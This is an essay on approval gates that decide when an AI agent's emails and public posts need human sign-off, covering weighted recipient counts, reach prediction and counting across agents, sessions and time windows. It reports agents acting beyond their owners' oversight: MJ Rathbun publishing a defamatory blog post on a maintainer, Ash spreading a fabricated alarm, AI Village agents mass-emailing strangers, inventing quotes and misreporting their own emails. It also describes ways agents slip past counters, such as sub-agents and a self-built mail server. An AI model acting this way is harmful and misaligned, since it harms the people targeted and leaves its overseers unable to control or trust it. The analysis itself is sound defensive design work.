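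In case study 11, which took place after the two weeks were over, a researcher deceived an agent called Ash about who was giving it instructions and invented an emergency in which a named person was trying to harm Ash's owner and all Jews. The researcher asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other people. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several participants had asked the researcher about the message. The name in it, Haman Harasha, is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", a villain in the Bible, so the message defamed no real person, but it would have if the researcher had used a real person's name.

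A rule that counted only strangers would have counted no one on the mailing list. It might still have caught the rest of the campaign. The later web version of the paper, by Shapira and colleagues, reports that Ash contacted 52 or more other agents, which would just reach the charity's threshold of 50 if agents count as recipients and Ash had not dealt with them before. But if Ash had written only to people it knew, the rule would have let the entire alarm through, even though an accusation does most damage among people who know the accused and trust the sender.

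One case can't establish how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and in another of their tests an agent refused to publish a fraudulent broadcast aimed at other agents. But an agent that sometimes refuses still needs a gate for the times it doesn't, and that gate has to give some weight to contacts.

### A weighted count

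A rule can include existing contacts without counting them in full. If S is the number of distinct strangers, C the number of distinct existing contacts and w the weight of one contact, then:

weighted count = S + w × C

With a weight of 0, only strangers count, and with a weight of 1, every distinct recipient counts equally. At 0.2, five contacts count as much as one stranger. The batch to 45 people, 5 of them strangers, then counts as 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13, well below the charity's threshold of 50. The next table applies different weights to the separate mailings to volunteers and strangers. Its last column gives the size at which the gate would hold a mailing sent only to contacts.

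| Weight of a contact | 40 volunteers | 300 strangers | Both mailings together | Contacts needed to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 4 | 300 | 304 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 300 | 308 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 300 | 320 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 300 | 340 | 50 |

At every weight, the gate holds the emails to the 300 strangers and lets the volunteer emails through. The result for the volunteer emails also depends on the threshold. With the charity's earlier threshold of 30, the gate would hold them at any weight of 0.75 or more, because 0.75 × 40 = 30.

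An owner can use the last column to choose the weight, which otherwise looks arbitrary. With a threshold T and a contact weight w, a mailing to contacts alone reaches the gate at T ÷ w people. If the threshold is 50, an owner who wants a human to check any mailing to 250 contacts would set the weight to 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. One who wants a check at 100 contacts would use 0.5. Choosing the size of mailing that needs a check is much easier than deciding how many contacts should count as one stranger.

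Separate thresholds of 50 for strangers and 250 for contacts would miss some mixed mailings. An email to 40 strangers and 200 contacts is below both, but its weighted count is 80.

Even at a very small weight, the largest mistakes exceed the threshold of 50. The nearly 100,000 customers whose addresses Bee Cheng Hiang exposed would count as nearly 20,000 people at a weight of 0.2 and nearly 100 at a weight of 0.001.

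Smaller mailings are more difficult. If Ash's mailing list had 40 members, they would count as 8. An owner could give contacts full weight whenever a message accuses a named person, but software would have to recognise accusations and would miss some. A cruder safeguard is to hold any message that goes to more than half of the address book, provided it goes to at least perhaps 20 people. The minimum lets an owner with four contacts still write to three of them. Few routine messages go to most of the people an owner knows, but if volunteers make up most of the charity's address book, it would have to exempt their list or accept the extra prompts.

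The lower weight also makes classification errors more serious. Each stranger misclassified as a contact lowers the total by 0.8. If an agent saved 240 strangers to the address book and the rule treated everyone in it as a contact, they would count as 48, and the mailing would pass the gate.

### The owner's contacts and the agent's

All of this assumes that an owner's relationships carry over to the agent, which many people would dispute. The volunteers know the coordinator but never agreed to hear from a program. A friend who receives a warm personal note may feel deceived on learning that an agent wrote it.

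If we fully accept this objection, everyone is a stranger to the agent, and the weighted count becomes a plain count of distinct recipients again. That seems too strict for organisations. The volunteers signed up for news of the charity's events, and an invitation to the repair café is such news whether the coordinator or an agent prepares it. They also know whom to complain to if the date is wrong, while a stranger may not.

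Recipients of personal mail care partly about who wrote it, so an owner could use a weight of 0.5 or even 1 for friends and family and keep 0.2 for customers and members. The higher weight involves a human sooner, though it doesn't make the note any more honest.

The objection holds for contacts that the agent made by itself. Ash had been running for only a few weeks, and its mailing list may well have included people whose only contact with it was the greeting emails. Under a test based on replies, an agent could write to 49 strangers, get 20 answers and then count those 20 people as 4. It could keep raising its own allowance this way without the owner ever speaking to any of them. Evidence of a relationship should therefore be a message that the owner wrote or approved, or consent that the person gave to the owner. People who have dealt only with the agent should keep a weight of 1.

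That would cause problems for a customer-service agent, whose customers may never deal with a human. The solution is to leave direct answers out of the count, as WhatsApp does for 24 hours after a customer writes. A customer who asks about a parcel then doesn't count when the agent answers, but counts in full if the agent writes a month later to advertise a sale.

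## Estimating who will see a public post

A public post, such as the charity's announcement to its 80,000 followers, has no recipient list, so a count of recipients, weighted or not, gives zero, or one if the software counts the act of posting. A threshold that covers posts needs another measure of reach.

### Five substitutes for a recipient list

Suppose the charity has kept records of its last 300 posts. It could use any of these numbers, all invented except the follower count it started with:

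| Measure | What it is | Known before posting? | The charity's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Accounts that have signed up to see the charity's posts | Yes | 80,000 |
| Typical views | The median, or middle value, of views for past posts | Yes, with records | 6,000 |
| Predicted reach | A program's estimate for this particular post | Yes, but it may be far off | 9,000 |
| One-in-a-hundred reach | The number of views that only 1% of posts exceed | Only roughly, and only with a long record | 240,000 |
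| Measured views | Views counted after a set time, such as 30 days | No | Unknown |

Follower count is the easiest to look up, but many followers will miss any given post, and people who don't follow the account may see it. Typical views correct for the first problem. The one-in-a-hundred reach addresses the second, since posts that spread beyond an account's usual audience are the most likely to do wide damage. Measured views count how often the post was actually seen, but they are zero at the moment of posting.

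If the gate applies at 10,000 views, followers and the one-in-a-hundred reach would trigger it, while typical views and the prediction would not. Suppose 60 of the 300 past posts went above 10,000. A rule based on typical views would have let all 300 through, while one based on followers would have held them all, including the 240 that stayed small. Followers, typical views and the one-in-a-hundred reach describe the account and hardly change from one post to the next, so a rule based on any of them would hold either every post or none. Only a prediction for the individual post could separate the 60 from the 240 in advance.

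The one-in-a-hundred reach also takes a long record to estimate. If posts are independent and the account's audience stays the same, the chance that a record of n posts contains at least one from the top 1% is:

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 95% for 300 posts but only 23% for 26, so a new account probably hasn't yet had the kind of post the measure is about.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software that had spammed Chris Boyd and his wife a few weeks earlier. On 10 February, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, it used GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss it in public, to propose a change that would make matplotlib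 faster. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code, so he closed the request. The maintainers had also reserved that task for beginners.

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent (Rathbun, 2026) describes how it looked through Shambaugh's past work, found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, and wrote and published a "scathing blog post" on its own website. It then commented on the closed request, addressing Shambaugh by username and linking to the post. By the agent's account, two hours had passed since it submitted the code. The blog post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and mixed real research with invented details.

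The story spread through other people's audiences. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply, to get his side on record before people came to believe the accusation. Willison (2026) linked to it on 12 February. The story went viral on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and by 19 February *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) had linked to a Wall Street Journal article about it. The technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never written. It later withdrew the article and admitted that AI had made them up.

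How much harm the post did is less clear. Shambaugh first called the attack "ineffectual", but the next day he judged it effective because about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. Those comments mostly appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. He told Weiss (2026) in March, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he did not consider the post libellous because its untrue parts weren't seriously defaming. His concern was that readers might come away with the wrong opinion.

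The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the owner called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. The owner had told the agent to blog often so the owner could follow its work without getting messages from it. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent stayed online for six days after the attack.

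Nobody can verify this statement. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. His record of the agent's activity shows that it published the post eight hours into an unbroken 59-hour run. No person could have kept up that regular activity for 59 hours, but someone could have stepped in briefly. The uncertainty matters less for an approval gate, because the gate would have held the post whether or not the owner knew about it. The post would have gone out only if the owner wanted it published or approved it without reading it.

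### What the measures would have shown

When the agent published the post, nearly every measure would have suggested a tiny audience. Counting recipients gives zero for the post and one for the comment that named Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a machine-compiled page and so a weak source, lists 169 followers for the agent's GitHub account. That count apparently dates from after the story had spread, so the agent probably had fewer followers when it published the post.

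According to the same page, the agent's website had 26 posts, all from 8 to 12 February. A three-day-old blog has hardly any record for estimating typical views, let alone the one-in-a-hundred reach. A prediction would probably also have been low, since Shambaugh saw little reason beforehand to expect the post to go viral.

Where the comment appeared was a better guide to its possible audience than the account that posted it, and software that considered the location might have estimated a larger audience. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, though this figure doesn't measure readership, since most users never look at the library's pull requests. GitHub also notifies people who follow a discussion, so a comment there has unseen recipients, like an email to a mailing list.

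Shambaugh worried most about a future employer's chatbot finding the post and reporting that he is prejudiced. A view count would also have missed this reader, because the chatbot would add only one view, perhaps years later.

### Why reach is hard to predict

Research on human platforms suggests that better software would not have solved this problem. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people on Twitter (now X) would repost a link, using only information available before it was posted. They used 852 million posts from February 2015, in which about 51 million users linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last week.

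They measured success by the share of the variation in reposts that a model could explain:

R² = 1 − (variation left unexplained ÷ total variation)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Models that used only information about the content, such as its topic and how the same link had done before, stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, brought the score close to 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts for the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, and no other information improved it much.

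This is a problem for a gate, because the useful information was about the account, and the charity could already get that from its own records. The text of the post added almost nothing to the estimate, even though the text is what distinguishes an attack on a programmer from a note about a bug fix.

Martin and colleagues tested how much more data could help by simulating 8 billion cascades (chains of reposts) on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they could know everything in advance except the effects of chance. A post's reproduction number is the average number of new people who pick it up from each person who shares it. When every post had the same reproduction number, the best possible score was about 0.93 in the settings closest to Twitter. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between posts, the best possible score fell to 0.60. Small errors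 in estimating the reproduction number also lowered it.

A simpler calculation shows why small differences can matter so much. If every reader brings in R new readers on average, and R is below 1, then:

expected readers = first readers ÷ (1 − R)

If each reader brings in R new readers on average, a post with 1,000 first readers would reach 5,000 people in total when R is 0.8, 10,000 when it is 0.9 and 20,000 when it is 0.95. Estimating R as 0.9 when it is really 0.95 would thus miss 10,000 people. For an ordinary post, with R around 0.2, an error of 0.05 would change the total by less than 100. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the posts that spread furthest, which are the ones a gate is meant to catch.

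The size of a post's audience also depends on who passes it on. *The structural virality of online diffusion* (Goel, Anderson, Hofman and Watts, 2015) measured the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade of reposts. If 1,000 people all repost directly from one account, the average is just under 2, but if the post passes along a single chain of the same length, the average is 334. Across a billion cascades on Twitter, the average was usually low, even for very popular content, which suggests that popularity came mostly from a few large broadcasts. The Shambaugh story seems to fit this pattern. The agent had few followers, but Hacker News and the press had many readers, and no model could have predicted that they would take an interest.

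Both studies count reposts rather than views, and both predate the feeds that now show people many posts from accounts they don't follow, so their exact scores may not carry over to agents. A gate only needs to predict whether the audience will pass a threshold, which Martin and colleagues point out is much easier than predicting its exact size. But it is easier because large cascades are rare. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in their data involved ten or more reposts, so a program that always answered "fewer than ten" would be right more than 97% of the time and would miss every large one. Predictions about agents' posts probably have the same problem, so for an owner buying a tool that predicts reach, the share of large posts it catches is a more useful measure than its overall accuracy.

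### Counting views in China and followers in Ethiopia

Lawmakers have attached penalties to online reach in two opposite ways. In China, defamation can bring up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, as Creemers (2013), in *China's new rules for online expression*, explains. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2013), issued jointly with the country's top prosecutors and still valid, defines "serious" for posts online. According to the text in Zhengzhou Evening News (2013), any one of these is enough:

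- at least 5,000 actual clicks or views, or at least 500 reposts, of the same defamatory item
- severe consequences such as mental disorder, self-harm or suicide of the victim or a close relative
- an administrative penalty for defamation in the previous two years
- other serious circumstances

The numbers can make a post criminal only if the person made up damaging facts and spread them or had others do so, altered existing material to the same effect, or knowingly spread someone else's fabrication in a particularly bad way. A court relied on the repost figure when it convicted the blogger Qin Zhihui of slandering a television host and two other public figures.

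Ethiopia's 2020 proclamation on hate speech and disinformation sets a heavier penalty for disinformation from a social media account with more than 5,000 followers, and an account's follower count exists before anything is posted.

The Chinese count follows the harm more closely, but the author doesn't control it. A post that was a minor matter when published can become a crime because strangers forward it. A user quoted in South China Morning Post's *Jail threat mainland internet users who spread rumours* pointed out that the easiest way to put someone in jail would be to forward his untrue post 500 times. In *China* (2013), Human Rights Watch objected to the whole interpretation, which it expected would make it easier to jail people for peaceful expression.

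Under the Ethiopian rule, people can check whether their account is above the follower threshold before they post. But the rule ignores how many people then see the post. The charity is above the threshold for every post it publishes, and so is an account with 6,000 followers who have all lost interest. MJ Rathbun's account, with 169 followers at most, would have been far below it.

Counting views after a post is published can't hold the post back, but it can trigger an alert. Martin and colleagues note that predictions get much better once they include how a post has begun to spread. An owner could set the software to pause the agent and send an alert when a post gets, for example, ten times the agent's usual number of views. MJ Rathbun kept working for about 51 hours after it published the attack, so an alert could have been useful. Deleting the post would not have removed the copies. An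 owner who leaves an agent running for six days after an uproar may also not respond to an alert, so the pause should be automatic and last until the owner ends it.

### Treating every open post as mass

The simplest rule treats anything that anyone can read as mass communication and holds it for approval, regardless of the account's size. It would have held both the attack and the comment that linked to it. It requires no view records or forecasts of reach, and an agent can't avoid it by opening a new account with no followers.

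The burden falls on agents whose ordinary work is public. On GitHub, an agent proposes changes, answers reviewers and corrects its code where anyone can read it. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes a software project organised around such agents. The project's form for new contributions prompts an agent to test its code, and automatic checks block changes that don't pass, so the agent comes back a few minutes later to see what is wrong. The maintainers now get almost no broken contributions.

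An agent that proposes ten code changes a day and writes four comments on each produces 50 public posts. At 30 seconds each, its owner would spend 25 minutes a day approving posts, most of which only a handful of people will read. The owner of MJ Rathbun wouldn't even answer the questions the agent did ask. Someone like that would turn off the approval requirement in the first week or approve everything without reading it.

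It makes more sense to start from the simple rule and exempt routine replies. A public comment could go out without approval if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It belongs to a discussion that the owner assigned to the agent, or answers a question that someone put to it.
2. The site or project accepts contributions from agents.
3. It doesn't link to anything the agent or its owner has published elsewhere.
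4. It makes no claims about a person's character or motives.

New posts and pages would still need approval, as would comments that fail any condition. The gate would have held MJ Rathbun's blog post because it was a new post, and the comment because it linked to the agent's own website. Software can check the third condition reliably, but the fourth needs a language model to judge the text, and the model will sometimes be wrong. An agent could put a whole accusation into a comment without any link, and then only the fourth condition could stop it.

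404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that another agent wrote several angry blog posts, similar to the attack on Shambaugh, about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. Under this rule, the agent's owner would have had to approve those posts and the Wikipedia articles it wrote earlier.

Approving blog posts is much less work than approving comments. The agent MJ Rathbun made 26 posts in five days, so its owner would have had about five a day to read. The owner mainly wanted the blog in order to see what the agent was doing, and a private page would have worked just as well. Many agents that keep a public diary could probably keep a private one without any loss to their owners. A post that needs to be public should expire unpublished if nobody approves it, as unapproved messages to large mailing lists do in Exchange Online.

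### Closed groups, journalists and sites for agents

A closed group falls between an email and a public post. If the agent can see that a group has 400 members, a message there has 400 recipients, and the charity can give the existing contacts among them a lower weight. If the agent can't see the number, the group should count as over the threshold, as with a mailing list of unknown size. Messages to a group that anyone can join without approval should count as public posts, even if it is called closed. In many groups new members can read old messages, so the number of recipients can also grow after the agent has written.

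A message to a journalist can reach a very large audience even though it has only one recipient. Suppose the charity's agent emails a reporter at a local newspaper with 40,000 readers and accuses the town council of closing the hall out of spite. The weighted count is 1, but if the newspaper prints the accusation, nearly everyone the charity knows will see it. The approval gate should therefore treat any message the agent sends in the hope of publication as a public post, whether it is a press release, a letter to the editor or a tip.

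The software can recognise messages to journalists partly from the owner's instruction ("get us into the paper") and partly from a list of press addresses. It will miss messages to freelance reporters who use ordinary email accounts. It will also hold some harmless answers about opening hours for approval, but few organisations write to journalists often enough for this to become a burden. Approving a message doesn't guarantee what gets published. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covers a case in which the publication itself added the false quotes.

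On some sites, most readers are other agents. Moltbook, the social network that Ash tried to use for its false alarm, lets humans post only through an AI agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues studied it for nine days as it grew from 149 agents to 27,269. The agents wrote 137,000 posts, and 55.1% of them got no comments. A rule based on the typical number of comments, which was zero, would therefore have let every post through.

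Posts that tried to manipulate other agents scored six times as high as normal posts and drew 2.1 times as many comments. This can be true even though content hardly mattered in the Twitter results. A type of post can do better on average while any single post's performance remains hard to predict, and Martin and colleagues looked at topics and websites, not at attempts to manipulate the reader. Scores and comments aren't views, but a measure based on an account's normal posts may underestimate the audience most for harmful posts.

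A post read only by programs can still reach people, because agents act for people and can carry a claim back to them, as Shambaugh feared an employer's chatbot would. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.9% of the responses to manipulative posts went along with them. Some readers that appear to be programs may also be people. 404 Media found a great deal of human activity on Moltbook posing as AI, and an early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, put the share at 54%.

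Posts on sites like Moltbook should need approval like any other public post, and there is more reason than elsewhere to hold them until they are approved. The median response time on Moltbook was 16 seconds, so other agents may already have answered a post or acted on it by the time an owner reads an alert.

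## Adding up across agents, sessions, accounts and time

A threshold on recipients or reach can catch one large mailing or one widely read post, but it misses a mailing sent in small pieces unless something adds them up. The agents of AI Village, the public experiment behind the thank-you notes to well-known programmers, had sent such a mailing a few weeks earlier. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

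That is about five emails per agent per day across four agents and 14 days. The agents work only on weekdays, as Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, so the average is 7.5 per working day. Both figures are far below the daily limits of Gmail and Exchange Online, and below the charity's threshold of 50.

Some days were busier than the average. Sage, the nonprofit that runs AI Village, gives the agents a new shared goal every few weeks. In October the goal was to reduce global poverty, so the agents built a website that tells people which benefits they may qualify for and wrote to charities about it. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a machine-written summary that may contain mistakes, reports that the agents divided up a list of organisations and contacted more than 50 in one day. If the four Claude agents shared these evenly,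 each wrote to about 13. In November the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that the agents sent 120 to 150 emails over five days, or six to eight per agent per day. At these rates, no single agent would have reached 50 in a day, but the agents' combined total did in October.

Such a total helps track errors as well as volume. Heifer International, the only charity to give the agents a real answer, turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had nevertheless "validated" the website, and all four agents repeated this to other charities in increasingly strong versions. Claude Opus 4.1 had its own rejection from Heifer in its notes but eventually wrote that Heifer was introducing the website worldwide. No single agent's total would have shown how far the false claim had spread.

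### The thank-you emails

On 22 December 2025, Sage asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. It advised them to pursue different ideas in parallel, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Several agents settled on thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), also machine-written, gives some of the daily numbers:

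| Agent | Emails on 22 December | Emails on 23 December |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 24 | 31 |
| Claude Opus | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet | not given | 14 |
| Known total | 35 | 57 |

No agent reached 50 on either day, but together they sent at least 57 emails on the second day and 92 over both.

The agents wrote every email separately. Willison reconstructed part of the log for Christmas Day, when Claude Opus thanked three creators of programming languages: Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike at 10:43. One polite email every quarter of an hour doesn't look like a mass mailing to a person watching the screen or to software that checks each email individually.

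Some recipients disagreed. Pike complained furiously in public. The programmer Dan Abramov told Claude Opus that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked it to raise the matter with the other agents. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon afterwards ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have given the instruction earlier, when the agents began writing to charities.

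The new instruction applies the "wrote first" test and allows no emails to strangers. Nobody has to add anything up, because a single email to a stranger breaks the rule. The rule is reasonable for an experiment, but a charity that wants its agent to find new supporters can't use it. The agents may also forget it, since it is only an instruction.

### Whose messages to add together

The counting unit is the agent, account, owner or other source whose messages are counted together. The next table shows six possible units applied to AI Village's emails of 23 December. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and a campaign is a set of messages with a common purpose.

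| Counting unit | Highest known total that day | How a mass mailing can stay below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Session | About 1 | The agent starts a new session |
| Agent | 31 | Several agents or sub-agents share the work |
| Account | 31 | The agent uses more accounts |
| Owner | 57 | Colleagues each have their own agent do part of it |
| Organisation | 57 | The organisation hires an outside agency |
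| Campaign | 57 | Someone presents one campaign as several |

Counting by agent or by account gives the same total here because every agent in AI Village has its own Google account. Counting by owner or by organisation also gives the same total, because Sage is both. At the charity, the totals could differ. If the coordinator and the fundraiser each run an agent, and each agent writes to 40 strangers about the repair café, the total is 40 for each owner but 80 for the organisation. If both agents send from the charity's general address, the account's total is also 80.

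A fixed threshold for a whole organisation can hold too many messages if the organisation is large, even though the organisation is the hardest unit to divide. At a university with 2,000 employees, if each employee's agent wrote to one stranger a day, the total would be 2,000 and a threshold of 50 would hold nearly all the messages for approval. Microsoft's limit for whole organisations avoids this problem by growing with the number of licences. But an approval threshold that grew in the same way would let one employee's agent use the allowance of everyone who sent nothing that day.

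The best main total is therefore the number of distinct recipients per campaign, counted across the whole organisation. The university's 2,000 unrelated emails then stay separate, while the two agents announcing the repair café share one total. The higher limit on all messages, regardless of content, can also apply to all of an owner's agents together. Messages that an agency sends for the charity count towards the charity's total too, since the charity caused them.

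All of this depends on the label that connects each message to the instruction behind it. Both the label and the count have to persist through new sessions and handoffs between agents.

### Why the agent should not keep the count

The easiest method is to tell the agent to count the people it has written to. This fails when a session ends without leaving a reliable record. Claude Opus needed four sessions to send its one email to Rob Pike. The first ended after it had typed the address, the second after the subject and the third after the text. A count that restarted each session would never have gone above one.

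Claude Opus had a record of its sent mail that lasted across sessions, because Gmail kept it. The Sent folder held 58 messages before the email to Pike and 59 afterwards. The agent checked this number to prove that it had done another act of kindness, but it or the software around it could also have used the number to recognize that the agent was sending a great deal of mail.

An agent's own notes are an unreliable way to count its messages, because the tally could be too high or too low. When Summer Yue's agent condensed its working memory, it lost an instruction, and it could lose a number the same way. In AI Village, an OpenAI model called o3 often invented placeholder data and later treated it as real. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported sending emails to promote its online shop, but a fan pointed out that it hadn't. According to one agent's analysis of the puzzle-game campaign, all 60 of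 Claude Haiku's emails to healthcare organisations arrived, which is hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's figure of a few dozen for all four agents over the full two weeks.

Other agents may not be able to read the tally either. The agents in AI Village discovered during the poverty campaign that they had separate file systems, so they couldn't see files that other agents had saved. They could have posted a running total in their group chat, but each would have had to remember to update it.

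### What a sub-agent knows about its task

When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent may also misjudge who asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, the automated check is a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the action. Inside a sub-agent, the delegating agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had asked for it.

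Suppose the charity's coordinator asks an agent to "help with Saturday's event". The agent decides on its own to write to 100 strangers and tells four sub-agents to write to 25 each. A check inside one sub-agent finds a clear instruction to email 25 people and an email that follows it. It can't detect that the coordinator never asked for the mailing or that three other sub-agents have the same task.

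Anthropic therefore runs the check at the handoff too, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task, and the check can refuse the delegation. Before the sub-agent's results go back, another check reviews everything the sub-agent did. If it finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the results. This may be enough for a programming task, because the delegating agent can discard bad code, but a warning about emails would come after the sub-agent had sent them.

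The same confusion can reset a count if the software creates a new label for every instruction. When it treats the delegating agent's message as an instruction, each of the four sub-agents gets its own label and its own total of 25. The software should copy the owner's original label into each handoff and create a new one only for a message from the owner. If a sub-agent starts further sub-agents, they should get the same label.

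Claude Code also counts blocked actions, and after three in a row or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and turns to a human. Counting by session makes sense here because repeated refusals suggest that something has gone wrong in the current run. It would be a bad way to count email recipients, because each new session's count would leave out the people already emailed.

### Counting where messages leave

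An organisation should count messages at the point where they leave it, such as its outgoing mail server. Messages from every agent, session and script pass through that point, and the agents can't edit the total. A counter inside an agent's mail tool would have missed the emails in AI Village, where the agents sent them through Gmail in a browser.

A mail server receives the account and the recipients but may not receive the label, because an agent that types into a web page may have no way to attach one. The safest default is to count all of an owner's unlabelled messages together. Agents that avoid the proper tool then reach the threshold sooner, because only messages sent through the tool get a separate total for each campaign.

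This works only if the agent has no other way to send messages. Willison's example of another way was a free webmail account, but an agent may not even need one. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduced an email from a self-described AI agent named Tenner. It reported that it had set up its own mail server without buying a domain or giving a card or phone number, and that other mail systems had accepted six of its seven messages. The owner had given Tenner full control of a rented server, so a counter on the owner's usual mail system would have missed them all. To count every message, an owner has to restrict which services the agent's computer can connect to.

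### Google's total for a whole domain

A mail provider can also add up the messages it receives by the domain they come from. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all messages from the same primary domain together. In its example, a business that sends 2,500 messages a day from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com is a bulk sender because both domains fall under solarmora.com. Bulk senders have to authenticate their mail and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click. If they don't, Google may reject their mail or send it to spam folders.

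AI Village's agents wrote from addresses at agentvillage.org, so a total for the domain would have included all of them and any agent that joined later. Nobody would have had to list the agents or work out which were cooperating. An owner whose agents share an email domain can get the same kind of total from their own mail server.

Google's threshold is far too high for an approval gate, though. All the emails AI Village attempted to send in two weeks come to 6% of Google's threshold for one day. Google also leaves out mail to Google Workspace accounts, which many organisations use, and counts messages rather than people.

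Counting by domain is also imperfect. An owner with two primary domains has two separate totals, and several senders may share one domain. Schneier reproduced a second email that came through another provider's domain because, its sender explained, most mail providers would not accept mail from the agent's own server. Counting by domain would have added that message to the provider's total.

A sender who meets Google's definition of a bulk sender on one day keeps that status permanently, whatever they send afterwards. This suits obligations that take little effort to keep up, such as including an unsubscribe link. It would be unreasonable for an approval gate, because the charity might send one large appeal in December and then have to approve every note to a volunteer for the rest of its existence. An approval gate therefore has to stop counting old messages at some point.

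### Fixed and sliding windows

Restarting the count every midnight is the obvious method, but it lets an agent reach twice the daily limit within minutes. If the limit is 100 recipients a day, an agent can write to 100 people at 23:50 and another 100 at 00:10 without exceeding it, even though 200 people have received a message within 20 minutes. An agent that stops at the limit and continues as soon as it is allowed to will produce this pattern without looking for a loophole.

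A sliding window always covers the last 24 hours. The 100 messages sent at 23:50 still count at 00:10, so the agent can't send more until 23:50 the next evening. The total in any 24 hours therefore never exceeds the limit, whereas a fixed window can let through up to twice its limit in that time.

Software can easily keep a sliding count of distinct recipients by storing the time of each recipient's latest message and counting the recipients messaged in the last 24 hours. If Ana gets an invitation on Monday evening and a reminder on Tuesday morning, she counts once and drops out of the total on Wednesday morning.

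Neither kind of daily window stops a slow mailing. An agent that messages 25 new strangers a day reaches 750 people in 30 days and 9,125 in a year. Catching a slow mailing requires a longer window as well as the daily one.

With a longer window, the total should include only messages sent without human approval. Otherwise, if the coordinator approves 300 invitations and they stay in a 30-day total, even the smallest follow-up needs approval for a month.

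Approval should cover particular messages to particular people, not a whole campaign. When AI Village's agents promoted their puzzle game, most began with accurate emails but started inventing things after five or ten. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went on to quote teachers who didn't exist. An owner who read the first five emails and approved the rest unseen would have missed this.

### Three windows in American criminal law

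American law on deceptive spam counts messages over three periods at once. Section 1037 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail*, applies to people who send "multiple" commercial emails by certain dishonest methods. A sender meets this test by sending more than 100 messages in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days or more than 10,000 in a year. Singapore's Spam Control Act uses the same three limits.

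The limits are not proportional to the length of the windows. The 30-day limit is only ten times the daily one, and the yearly limit is ten times the 30-day one. Someone can have a few busy days but can't keep up the same rate:

| Messages every day | Total in 30 days | Total in a year | First limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 810 | 9,855 | None |
| 33 | 990 | 12,045 | Yearly, on day 304 |
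| 50 | 1,500 | 18,250 | 30-day, on day 21 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 | 30-day, on day 11 |
| 101 | 3,030 | 36,865 | Daily, on day 1 |

A sender who wants to stay below all three limits can average only about 27 messages a day in the long run, however they distribute them, because the yearly limit is 10,000 (10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 27.4).

Section 1037 prohibits certain ways of sending mass email, not mass email itself. It covers breaking into a computer to send messages, relaying messages to disguise their origin, falsifying headers, registering accounts or domains under a false identity, and taking over internet addresses that belong to someone else. The Department of Justice says the offences are meant for more egregious cases, particularly those where spammers have gone to some length to hide. The maximum prison sentence is normally one year, but it rises to three for some offences, including those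 with 25 times the basic volume, such as more than 2,500 messages in 24 hours.

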